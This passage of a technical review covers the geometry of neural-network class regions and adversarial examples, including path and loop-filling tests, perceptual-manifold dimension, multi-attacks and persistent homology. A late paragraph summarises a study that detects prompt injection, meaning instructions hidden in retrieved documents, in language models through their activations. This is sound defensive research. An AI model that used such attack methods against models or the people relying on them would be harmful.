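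The regions are connected but not convex. A random weighted average of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but averages of five or more images usually lost it. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that sampling does not formally prove the regions are connected, because another region could cross the path between two samples.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, joined images without such repairs. They trained a 12-layer network to tell CIFAR-10 ships from planes, then examined the straight line between every pair of correctly classified ships in the test set. Of these lines, 89% stayed inside the "ship" region. Chains of straight lines through other ships joined the remaining pairs, and even the least connected ship had direct lines within the region to 220 others.

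Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concluded that the region is star-shaped. That would require a single point that can be joined to every other point in the region by a straight line that stays inside it, and the chains do not establish this. Their network was also an easier case than most, because it had only two classes and took as input 200 wavelet coefficients, numbers that summarise an image's coarse and fine structure, instead of 3,072 pixel values.

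A small test on a larger network agrees with both results. In *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, Gu and Borovykh (2023) tried to connect 25 pairs of same-class CIFAR-10 images with paths that stay inside the class region of a ResNet50. A straight line worked for 19 pairs. For the other six, they divided the line into a chain of points and moved the points towards lower loss until all of them had the right label.

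### How adversarial images connect to ordinary ones

The paths from photographs to attacked images are the most useful for locating adversarial examples. If an attack makes CaffeNet label a picture of something else "puma", the altered picture lies in the same connected piece of the puma region as photographs of pumas. In these tests, at least, adversarial examples were not in pockets cut off from the rest of their class region.

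The loss can still be high along a straight line between a real image and an adversarial one that the network assigns to the same class. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) measured GoogLeNet's loss along 5,000 lines that each joined two real images of the same class, and 5,000 that each joined a real image to an adversarial one assigned to its class. The median of the highest loss on each line was 1.79 for the real pairs and 5.99 for the adversarial pairs, which correspond to probabilities of about 17% and 0.25% for the shared label. In the paper's example of a real image and an adversarial one, a low-loss path also needed more repairs than the paths between real images.

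The content of the images may explain part of this difference. In that example, the real image was a golf ball and the adversarial one was a revolver that the network labelled "golf ball". Halfway between them, the revolver is still visible but the perturbation has only half its strength. A path between two photographs of golf balls has no such conflict between the visible object and the label.

Some adversarial images can be joined to an ordinary image of the class the network assigns them by a straight line that stays inside that class's region. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from a photograph of a goose and moved it in small steps towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step, they removed the part of the movement that lay along the loss gradient, so that a ResNet-50's confidence in "goose" hardly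 changed, and added a small correction to keep it high. The final image looked almost identical to the terrier photograph, but the network labelled it "goose" with high confidence. Its confidence in "goose" also stayed high along the whole straight line back to the original photograph.

The same thing happened for all pairs among five photographs from different classes, in both an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. This suggests that connectedness does not depend only on the weaknesses that adversarial training removes. On the adversarially trained network, however, the final pictures sometimes showed traces of the starting image. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the region around each photograph as star-like, with a limb reaching towards a near-copy of each image from another class. Confidence dropped rapidly just beyond the end of a limb.

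### Network width and disconnected regions

In *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein proved that every class region of a network is connected if the network meets three conditions. No hidden layer may have more units than the layer before it, counting the input as a layer. The weight matrices must have full rank, as nearly all matrices do. Each unit must also apply a continuous, strictly increasing function that can output any real number. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, meets the last condition, but ReLU does not.

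The proof works backwards from the output. In the last hidden layer, the points where a given class scores highest satisfy a few linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, which is connected. Inverting the activation function keeps the set connected because the inverse is continuous. Inverting the weights also keeps it connected, since this only adds directions that the weights map to zero. The argument fails when a layer is wider than the one before it. The layer's possible values then form a lower-dimensional surface, which can intersect a connected set in several separate pieces.

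The width limit is exact. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a network with two inputs and two hidden units could learn only connected regions, but a network with three hidden units learned disconnected ones. Most image classifiers far exceed this limit. For example, the first layer of a small CIFAR-100 network discussed below turns 3,072 input values into 65,536. Such a network could have disconnected regions, so only experiments can show whether it does.

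Nguyen and colleagues argue that connectedness can be harmful. They rotated a handwritten 1 by up to 5° to make one class, and by 15° to 20° in either direction to make another. The second class has two separate parts, but a network with 784 hidden units, the same number as its inputs, had to join them in one connected region. One path between the parts ran through an adversarial image, a nearly upright 1 that the network placed in the tilted class. The theorem does not require the path to pass this close to the upright digits, since there are many ways around them in 784 dimensions.

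### Filling a loop to test for holes

A connected region can still have a hole, as a flat ring does. A loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring. Within any region, a loop can shrink to a point exactly when it is the edge of a stretched or folded disc that lies entirely in that region. Finding such a disc therefore shows that the loop does not surround a hole.

A high-dimensional space can also have holes that keep a loop from shrinking to a point. In three dimensions, an infinitely long pole traps a loop around it, but a loop around a ball can slip off. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, an obstacle has to extend in at least 3,070 dimensions to trap a loop. Checking loops also misses cavities, because every loop in a hollow shell can shrink to a point.

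In May 2026, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, reported what they believe is the first such test of deep image classifiers. They took four images with the same predicted label and joined them in a ring using Fawzi and colleagues' path method. They then kept this loop fixed and tried to fill it:

1. Place a patch between the four images. The point with coordinates u and v, each between 0 and 1, is the weighted average (1−u)(1−v)x₀₀ + u(1−v)x₁₀ + (1−u)v x₀₁ + uv x₁₁, where the x's are the images.
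2. Check the labels of a grid of points on the patch.
3. If any label is wrong, divide the patch into four, with new corners at its centre and at the midpoints of its edges. New corners on the outer edge come from the fixed loop.
4. Push every new interior corner that has the wrong label back into the region with a small targeted attack.
5. Repeat the process on the smaller patches, up to 14 levels deep.

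A patch passes if all its grid points have the right label. It also passes, without a grid check, if its four corners have the right label and are at most half a grey level apart. This distance is the root-mean-square difference over all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. If any patch still fails at the last level, the loop counts as unresolved.

The procedure filled all 6,000 loops, one for each of the 1,000 predicted labels on each of six ImageNet classifiers. No loop needed more than 10 levels.

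| Classifier | Loops filled | Filled without subdivision | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

The differences between classifiers are hard to interpret because each classifier had its own set of loops. Swaminathan and Akgün found that even joining the same four images in a different order changed whether subdivision was needed in about one class in five.

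They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The procedure filled all 2,000 loops for two trained copies of a small convolutional network. An untrained copy gave every test image the same label, so they subtracted each class's average score to get a usable variety of labels. For two untrained networks adjusted this way, the procedure filled only 877 of 1,520 loops, and the typical attempt needed about 7.5 times as many patches as on the trained networks.

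The comparison shows that the procedure can fail on a real network, which makes its complete success on trained ones more informative. The 643 unresolved loops do not prove that the random networks' class regions have holes, since the procedure may have missed a filling. The adjustment also changes the class regions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

### A region with a known hole

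Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether the procedure can detect a hole by building an artificial region that has one. The region is a flat ring in two of its 3,072 coordinates, and the other 3,070 can take any value. They ran the procedure on one loop that went around the hole and another that stayed on one side of it. For every hole size, the procedure immediately filled the loop that stayed on one side. The table shows the results for the loop around the hole, which cannot be filled without leaving the region.

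| Hole radius, in grey levels | Radius ÷ resolution | Winding loop | Patches that failed at the last level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | unresolved | 14,732 |
| 4 | 8 | unresolved | 1,456 |
| 1 | 2 | unresolved | 96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | unresolved | 24 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | filled, hole missed | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | filled, hole missed | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | filled, hole missed | 0 |

The procedure detected holes with a radius of at least half a grey level, which was its resolution, and missed those with a radius of half that or less. Swaminathan and Akgün caution that these limits apply to this particular region and loop. A hole in a trained network's class region could have a much less regular shape.

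Changing every pixel value by half a grey level is imperceptible, but the change is not small compared with an adversarial perturbation. In an ImageNet picture with 150,528 pixel values, it is an ℓ2 distance of about 0.76 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Shamir and colleagues' attack on an ImageNet network needed an average distance of 0.149. A patch can therefore be small enough to pass and still be several times wider than a typical adversarial perturbation is long.

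Wrong labels do occur inside such patches. When Swaminathan and Akgün checked two finished Swin-T surfaces on a finer grid, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label. All six were on one surface, in patches that had been accepted because of their size. That surface is therefore not entirely inside the class region, although a slightly different surface filling the same loop might be.

For 112 loops that the procedure filled at every resolution tested, the average number of patches rose from 820 at one grey level to 29,514 at an eighth of a grey level, a factor of about 3.3 for each halving. With each halving, the number should at most double if the difficult places were isolated points or curves on the surface, and quadruple if they covered the whole surface. The surfaces therefore seem to run close to the decision boundary over much of their area, perhaps because the repair step leaves points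 only just inside the region. The repair step also failed on 13 of 588 attempts at resolutions other than half a grey level.

The choice of loops also limits the result. For each label, Swaminathan and Akgün used the first four suitable images that the classifier assigned to it. The loops joined these images by nearly straight paths, so they enclosed only a small part of each class region. None of the ImageNet loops was designed to pass through adversarial examples or noise, so the experiment could have missed a hole near those points.

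The surfaces may also leave the image manifold, and even the allowed range of pixel values, because a mixture of four photographs is rarely a natural picture and the repairs are small adversarial perturbations. The results therefore describe class regions in the whole input space. The part of a region that contains natural images could be disconnected or have holes even if the full region is connected and has none.

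### Connected regions can contain disconnected adversarial sets

An attacker can use only the misclassified inputs within the budget, and these can form several separate pieces even when each class region is connected. In the earlier example of a clean image midway between two flat boundaries, the correctly labelled slab is convex and so has no holes, but the adversarial set is two separate caps.

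The wrongly labelled region can also be connected. Suppose the slab ends far outside the ball, like a large tile floating in a room. A path can then go around the tile's edge from one side to the other, and every loop outside the tile can shrink to a point. Both class regions would therefore pass perfect path and loop tests, but the adversarial set would still be in two pieces, because the path around the edge goes far beyond the budget.

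The adversarial set is disconnected here because the correctly labelled points form a wall across the ball. If the correct region were narrow in two perpendicular directions, like a long beam, the wrongly labelled points in the ball would surround it. They would form a connected set containing a loop that cannot shrink to a point without leaving the set. The number of pieces therefore depends on the part of input space considered, so *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) defines the number of connected regions for a chosen subset of the space.

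Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, tested connectedness inside the ball directly. They ran projected gradient descent twice on the same image from different random starts, which gave two adversarial perturbations, δ₁ and δ₂. They then joined these with the curve

B(t) = (1−t)²δ₁ + 2t(1−t)δ_c + t²δ₂, with t running from 0 to 1

and adjusted the control point δ_c to raise the loss along the curve. They moved any point outside the ball back into it, then checked the labels at 50 points between the ends.

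The experiment covered 25 cases with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 25 with a vision transformer on ImageNet. Under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the networks misclassified every point tested. Under ℓ1, they misclassified 99.9% of the points on CIFAR-10 and all of them on ImageNet.

Curving the path was hardly necessary on ImageNet, where every point tested on the straight lines was also misclassified under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, as were 97.6% under ℓ1. The midpoint between two equally long perturbations in opposite directions would be the clean image, which is correctly classified, so the two runs must have ended on roughly the same side of the image each time. Kim and colleagues' evidence for the advantage of curved paths, which they emphasise, comes mainly from a different task, in which each perturbation on the path has to make the model misclassify two images.

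These results make it unlikely that attacks often end in separate pieces, but they cannot rule out pieces that attacks rarely reach. Suppose every adversarial set had two pieces, and each run had a 10% chance of ending in the second. A pair of runs would then end in different pieces 18% of the time, and the chance that all 25 pairs would end in the same piece would be 0.7%. If each run had a 1% chance of ending in the second piece, that chance would be 61%.

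The images also all showed cats, and the budgets were large for networks without adversarial training. The ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.5. At that distance, Paiton and colleagues found at least ten orthogonal adversarial directions around every image they tested on an ordinary network. Adversarial sets that are connected at this budget could still be separate caps at a smaller one.

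## How much of input space each class occupies

A CIFAR-10 classifier gives one of ten labels to every possible input, including static, so its ten class regions together fill the whole cube of possible pixel values. The average region fills a tenth of the cube, whether or not the network is robust. Natural pictures fill almost none of the cube, so a class region must contain far more than the pictures people would put in that class.

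In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli argue that this mismatch is the origin of adversarial examples. In their view, each class region takes up so much of input space that every image is close to every class region. They measure a region's size by its dimension, not its volume.

### Perceptual manifolds and two estimates of dimension

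Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀}

Here D is the ambient dimension, p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c, and the threshold p₀ is usually 0.9. To sample this set, they started from an image of uniformly random pixel values and took gradient steps to raise p(c | x), clipping pixel values to the permitted range, until the probability passed p₀. They repeated this up to a million times per class and estimated the dimension of the resulting samples in two ways.

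The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it equals

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate is related to local intrinsic dimensionality. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest sample by the distance to the nearest. On an evenly sampled d-dimensional surface, a share μ^−d of the samples have a ratio above μ, so the median ratio is 1.41 if d is 2 and 1.035 if d is 20. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate of d grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their high values as lower bounds.

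### Thousands of dimensions against ten or twenty

The table compares natural photographs with samples from the perceptual manifolds of networks without adversarial training. Inputs have 3,072 dimensions in the first two rows and 150,528 in the last two.

| Network | Participation ratio, photographs | Participation ratio, manifold | Two-neighbour, photographs | Two-neighbour, manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
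| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | about 10 | about 3,000 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | about 20 | over 130,000 | not measured | not measured |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |

One version of the paper puts the first manifold's participation ratio at 3,060. On ImageNet, the confidence threshold was 0.8.

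CLIP compares the embeddings of pictures and texts instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues defined a text's perceptual manifold as all pictures whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the text's embedding. The manifold for the meaningless text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" had about the same estimated dimension as those for real scene descriptions, and the samples for both looked like static.

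Natural pictures typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and static reaches about 0.25. The threshold of 0.6 therefore excludes typical cat photographs from CLIP's perceptual manifold for a cat.

Salvatore and colleagues then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a standard set of attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under all of these attacks, here with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio averaged about 250 and the two-neighbour estimate about 150, still far above the values for photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio also tended to be lower for more robust networks.

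The values also varied between classes of the same network:

| Network's name on RobustBench | Robust accuracy | Participation ratios reported for single classes |
|---|---|---|
| Wong2020Fast | 43.21% | 3,016 (frog) to 1,397 (dog) |
| Wu2020Adversarial_extra | 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) |
| Peng2023Robust | 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) |

The samples for the classes in the last two rows looked recognisably like the animals, whereas nearly all others looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network cannot become robust unless its perceptual manifolds shrink towards the dimension of human concepts. But Wong2020Fast withstands the attacks on 43% of test images, and its frog manifold has a participation ratio close to the maximum. A network can therefore be considerably robust without much reduction in its participation ratio.

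Some text copies of the paper give two-neighbour values of 289, 2138 and 289 for the horse, dog and deer samples in the last row. These conflict with the average of about 150 in the main text. The leading 2 is probably a garbled "≥", in which case the values are at least 89, 138 and 89 and fit the trend.

### An ellipsoid in a cube

To explain why a higher dimension should bring a class closer to every image, Salvatore and colleagues model the perceptual manifold as a filled ellipsoid with d axes, centred on a random point of the D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is about

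(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the semi-axes. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. Two random points of the cube differ by 1/6 in squared distance along each direction on average, and the ellipsoid can't make up any of this difference. The second term treats the ellipsoid as a ball of radius R in its own d directions and measures how far outside that ball the point lies.

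The paper's example has semi-axes spread evenly between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. For d = 20 and D = 3,072, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. The second term is zero because √(20/6), about 1.8, is less than R. For d = 3,072, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11.

The paper gives a squared distance of about 50 for the full-dimensional case, whereas the formula gives 11. The formula underestimates the distance because it replaces the ellipsoid with a ball, and a random point can lie far beyond the ellipsoid's short axes even if it is close to a ball of average radius. Solving for the nearest point of an ellipsoid with these semi-axes gives an expected squared distance of about 52, so the paper's figure is right for the ellipsoid.

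Both values are too large to explain adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of at most 1.7 on CIFAR-10.

The decline from 509 also depends on the ellipsoid having exactly zero thickness in the missing directions. An ellipsoid with 20 long axes and 3,052 extremely short ones would have the full 3,072 dimensions, but the squared distance would still be about 509. In the model, the number of dimensions affects the distance only through the ellipsoid's width in each direction.

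### Every perceptual manifold has full dimension

A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so a real perceptual manifold is an open set within the cube. If it contains any image, it contains a small ball of the full 3,072 dimensions, so it has some thickness in every direction and its topological dimension is 3,072. This is true whether or not the network is robust.

The participation ratio must therefore measure how evenly the samples spread over different directions. It doesn't measure volume, because shrinking a set by the same factor in every direction leaves the ratio unchanged. A cube with sides of 0.9 has a participation ratio of exactly 3,072, yet it fills only 0.9^3072, or about 10^−141, of the original cube.

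Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the gap in their dimension estimates implies exponentially many inputs that networks, but not people, assign to a class. This conclusion is probably right, but it already follows from the network having to give one of ten labels to every point in the cube. Robust networks also have to do this, so it can't explain why ordinary networks are easier to fool. One could measure a perceptual manifold's volume directly by counting how many random images the network assigns to the class with enough confidence, without any gradient steps.

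### How much of the estimate is the starting noise

The search starts from static, which varies equally in every direction. If a tiny change is enough to reach the target class, the resulting images are still almost pure static and vary almost equally in every direction. We can calculate what both estimators would give for a million unaltered images of static.

For the participation ratio, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the effect of a limited number of samples N. When the samples include every coordinate, as they do here, it reduces to

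1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/N + 1/(true ratio)

For static, the true ratio is D. A million samples therefore give about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet.

The squared distances from one image of static to all the others are nearly Gaussian, with a mean of D/6 and a standard deviation of √(D/30). The two-neighbour estimate depends on how quickly the number of images rises with distance at the extreme lower end of this distribution, where the two nearest of a million images lie.

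| Input dimensions | Estimator | Static alone, calculated | Reported for ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | Participation ratio | 3,063 | about 3,000 (CIFAR-10) |
| 3,072 | Two neighbours | about 460 | at least 500 (CIFAR-10) |
| 150,528 | Participation ratio | 130,800 | over 130,000 (ResNet-50) |
| 150,528 | Two neighbours | about 3,460 | at least 3,450 (CLIP) |

The reported values are close to those for static alone. CLIP's participation ratio of over 135,000 is slightly higher than what a million independent samples should give, so that estimate probably used more samples or an extrapolation.

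The paper's measurements of how far the search travels support this interpretation. The squared distance from the starting static to the end point was close to zero for the perceptual manifolds with the highest participation ratios and about 600 for those with the lowest. The average between two unrelated images of static is 512. So in robust networks, the search replaces the static with a more structured picture.

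This difference between networks is real, but it weakens the case for dimension as the cause. Salvatore and colleagues present two successful predictions, that more robust networks have lower-dimensional manifolds and that these manifolds are farther from random images. But if the search moves only a short way, the samples keep the spread of the static they started from, so short distances and high participation ratios would occur together even if dimension had no effect on distance. The sampling method also varied somewhat, because the search sometimes needed added noise or momentum to succeed on the more robust networks.

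On CIFAR-10, the participation ratio levelled off as the number of samples approached a million, so the paper's sample was large enough. But adding more samples that start from static cannot remove the static's influence. The samples from ordinary networks also had a flat frequency spectrum, and their main directions of variation matched those of photographs no better than chance. We would expect both results if the samples were still mostly static.

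In the most relevant check, the search for the "truck" manifold started from photographs of other classes instead of static. Across networks, the distances from photographs were slightly shorter than the distances from static and correlated strongly with them. Static is therefore a reasonable substitute for photographs when measuring distance, but the check did not re-estimate dimension. For an ordinary network, the search changes the photographs very little, so the participation ratio of the resulting samples would probably be close to that of the photographs themselves. The same perceptual manifold could then appear to have about ten dimensions or about 3,000, depending on the starting points.

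The human side of the comparison also depends on the choice of samples, because photographs are a small selection from all the pictures that a person would confidently call a cat. For example, a person would still recognise the cat if its photograph filled a quarter of a 224-by-224 picture and static filled the rest. If the photographs have a participation ratio of 20 and a typical pixel spread of 0.25, the participation ratio for these mixed pictures would be about 500. Faint noise doesn't usually change what a person sees in a photograph either, so the set of pictures that people recognise as cats has full topological dimension too.

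### Random cuts through input space

In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues used a method that does not depend on the spread of samples. They chose a random flat subspace of d dimensions through a training image from outside the target class. They then searched this subspace for an input that the network assigned to the target class with high probability, and repeated the search for different values of d.

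Flat subspaces generally intersect if their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the input space. In three dimensions, for example, a line generally meets a plane but misses another line. Fort and colleagues therefore assign a class region an effective dimension of D − d if searches in random d-dimensional subspaces typically reach a 50% probability for that class. For a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, all ten classes had effective dimensions above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach that probability. Drawing the starting points from a different distribution made no difference.

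This is better evidence that class regions extend widely in input space, but it still doesn't show that they are close to every image. The theory behind the method projects the region onto a sphere around the starting point, which discards the region's distance from that point. If the target class fills everything beyond a flat boundary, almost any straight line through the starting point eventually reaches it, so the effective dimension is about 3,071 whether the boundary is 0.1 or 10 away.

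The trend with robustness was also the opposite of the one found in 2026. Among many versions of WideResNet, those whose class regions had higher effective dimensions were more robust to Gaussian noise and to 15 common kinds of image corruption. Larger training sets also raised the effective dimension, while training on random labels lowered it. Robustness to corruption is different from robustness to attacks, and the two studies measured dimension differently, so both trends may be real. But robust networks don't always have lower-dimensional class regions.

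The two papers also disagree about photographs. For single CIFAR-10 classes, the 2022 paper gives a participation ratio of about 260, while the 2026 paper gives about 10. The 2022 value conflicts with the same paper's report that about 98 directions account for 90% of a class's variance. In that case, the sum of the squared variances is at least 0.9²/98 of the square of the total variance, so the participation ratio can be at most 98/0.81, or about 121.

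### One perturbation for many images

A class could fill much of input space and still be split into small pieces scattered among other classes' regions around each image. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, tried to estimate the number of regions around an image by attacking many images at once. He chose a random target label for each of n images, then searched for a single perturbation P that, when added to every image, would make the classifier give each one its target label. He searched with an ordinary gradient method, lowering the average loss over the n perturbed images.

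Fort mainly attacked a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. After 200 steps, every image reached its target class in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches, more images reached their targets in total, but some did not. Images of random noise were about as easy to redirect as photographs. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on random labels were easier to attack this way, and averages of several networks were harder.

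The perturbations were larger than those in most attacks. The largest change to any pixel shrank at higher resolution, but it remained well above the usual 8/255 even at the highest resolution. Many of the regions these perturbations reach may therefore lie outside the adversarial set at a normal budget.

### From 100 images to 10^300 regions

Fort's estimate assumes that N small regions, or cells, surround each image, and that a perturbation carries each image into a cell with a random label. With C labels, the chance that one image lands on its target is 1/C, and the chance that all n do is 1/C^n. For a suitable perturbation to exist, there must be about

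N ≈ C^n

cells to choose from. With C = 1,000 and n = 100, this is 1,000^100, or 10^300.

The calculation assumes that the labels reached from different images are independent. Fort tested this indirectly by attacking noisy copies of a single image. With little noise, one perturbation could not send the copies to different targets. The copies behaved like unrelated images only when the noise was so strong that the network no longer recognised the original. The assumption is therefore plausible for different images but fails for near-copies.

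Even if the labels are independent, the number of cells around each image doesn't have to be C^n. For example, suppose one image in a plane changes its label when P moves it more than 1 to the right, and another when P moves it more than 1 upwards. Perturbations can produce all four combinations of labels, but each image has only two cells around it. With n images that each respond to a different perpendicular direction, there are 2^n combinations but still two cells per image.

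The same construction works with more labels. Suppose each of 100 images is surrounded by 1,000 regions, one per label, and each label's score rises in its own direction. All of these directions could be perpendicular to one another, because there are 100,000 of them and the input has 150,528 dimensions. One perturbation could then move each image to any label chosen for it, giving 10^300 possible combinations. Each region would also be convex, since the scores around each image are linear. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows that a successful multi-attack doesn't require 10^300 cells around an image.

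This construction would also help explain why multi-attacks need large perturbations. As with universal perturbations, steps of length d in 100 perpendicular directions add up to a perturbation of length 10d.

Even if there are very many cells around an image, they could still belong to one connected class region, like the two ends of the horseshoe described earlier. Fort optimised two perturbations that, together with a starting image, define a flat plane in input space. Within this plane, the points labelled "laptop" spelled "AGI". The three letters are separate in the plane, but paths through the other 150,526 dimensions could join them. The path experiments on ImageNet networks found such connections for every pair of images tested.

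Fort also found a class region that extended a long way in one direction. He optimised a perturbation P so that a picture of a bird would get the label "nematode" after he added P, 2P and so on up to 60P. The network also gave that label at the points in between, and beyond 60P up to about 160P.

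## What a topological analysis of adversarial samples would have to measure

Persistent homology looks like the right tool for finding out how many pieces an adversarial set has and whether it has holes, because it analyzes a whole set of points at once, while paths and filled loops test one connection at a time. So far, researchers have mostly applied it to activity inside networks rather than to adversarial sets.

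### Components, loops and bars

Seven points lie in a plane. Six are the corners of a regular hexagon with side length 1, and the seventh is outside it, 1.58 from each of two neighbouring corners. Each point is the centre of a ball of radius r, which grows.

The seven balls start as separate components. When r reaches 0.5, the balls around neighbouring corners touch, so the six corner balls become one component and form a ring around an empty middle. At r = 0.79, the seventh ball touches the two nearest corner balls. This joins the last two components and encloses a small gap, which fills at r = 0.83. At r = 1, the corner balls reach the centre of the hexagon and fill the ring.

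| Feature | Radius at birth | Radius at death |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 0 | never |
| Five components | 0 | 0.50 |
| One component (the seventh point) | 0 | 0.79 |
| Large loop | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Small loop | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Each interval from birth to death is a bar, and the full list is the barcode. Analysts usually read long bars as real features and short ones as noise. Here the long loop bar comes from the hexagon and the short one from the stray point. Fasy and colleagues (2013) developed statistical methods for deciding which bars can be distinguished from noise.

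Most software uses a shortcut, the Vietoris–Rips complex, which joins any two points closer than a chosen distance and fills in a triangle or tetrahedron as soon as all its edges are present. With these seven points, the shortcut misses the small loop because it fills that triangle immediately. It also produces a cavity when the chosen distance is between 1.73 and 2, although the points lie in a plane. Each corner of the hexagon is then joined to every other corner except the opposite one, and the resulting triangles form a hollow octahedron.

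### From decision boundaries to network activity

*Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody, 2018) adapted the method to decision boundaries. Its labelled complex joins nearby points of opposite classes, then joins any two points of the same class that share a neighbour in the other class. Points far from the other class stay unjoined, so the complex follows the boundary. One version adjusts the joining distance to the local density of points. It found all 25 loops in artificial data whose boundary consisted of circles of very different sizes, and gave them similar persistence.

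They then trained a network on each of the 45 pairs of classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. To score a network's complexity, they added up the lifetimes of components and loops among the test images, using the network's own labels. On average, a network did better on a new pair of classes if its score was close to the new data's score. For example, the data for 0s and 4s scored 479. The network for 0s and 9s scored 525 and classified 96.08% of these digits correctly, while the network for 0s and 5s scored 1,058 and got only 63.41% right. But a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 5 does, which could explain this example without topology.

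These scores reveal little about where the boundary is. The points are clean test images, which are usually much farther from one another than from the boundary, so the complex mainly reflects how the two classes lie relative to each other. In the paper's MNIST tables, the loop totals are identical for the true labels and the networks' labels in all 45 tasks. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) warns that such complexes may need very large samples and describes a later method that uses active learning to choose a small but informative sample.

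Researchers studying adversarial inputs have mostly looked inside the network. In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) turned the network's response to each image into a graph. Its nodes are the network's units, and the strength of each connection is the absolute value of the weight times the activation passing through it. They added connections from strongest to weakest and recorded when components appeared and merged. A detector based on these records identified adversarial MNIST digits with 98% accuracy.

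In a follow-up paper, *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) trained a simple classifier on the parts of the graph that these components pick out. It recovered the original class for 70% to 83% of adversarial images on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which means that much of the original image's activity survives the attack.

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, kept only the connections whose weights had grown least during training, because they expected adversarial inputs to use these more than clean inputs do. Their detector had a higher AUC than the LID detector on three of four combinations of dataset and network, and about the same on CIFAR-10. A detector that used the raw connection strengths, without homology, was also competitive on the small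 networks, so some of the signal is not topological.

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) applied persistent homology to six language models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. They compared ordinary prompts with prompts in which an attacker had hidden instructions in a retrieved document. At each layer, they drew 64 random subsamples of 4,096 activations from each kind of prompt and summarized each subsample's barcode with 41 numbers. Activations from the attacked prompts formed fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances and persisted over a wider range.

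A logistic regression on these summaries separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. But each input summarised 4,096 activations, whereas a linear method in the same paper was at least 99.5% accurate on single activations. The most influential summary was the average distance at which components merge, which mainly measures how far apart the activations are.

Two other studies that use homology could be mistaken for analyses of the adversarial set. *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (2025) detects attacks from the topology of image and text embeddings. *Topo-ADV* (2026) describes an attack that alters the loops and cavities of a single three-dimensional object to make a classifier mislabel it.

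### A measurement in pixel space

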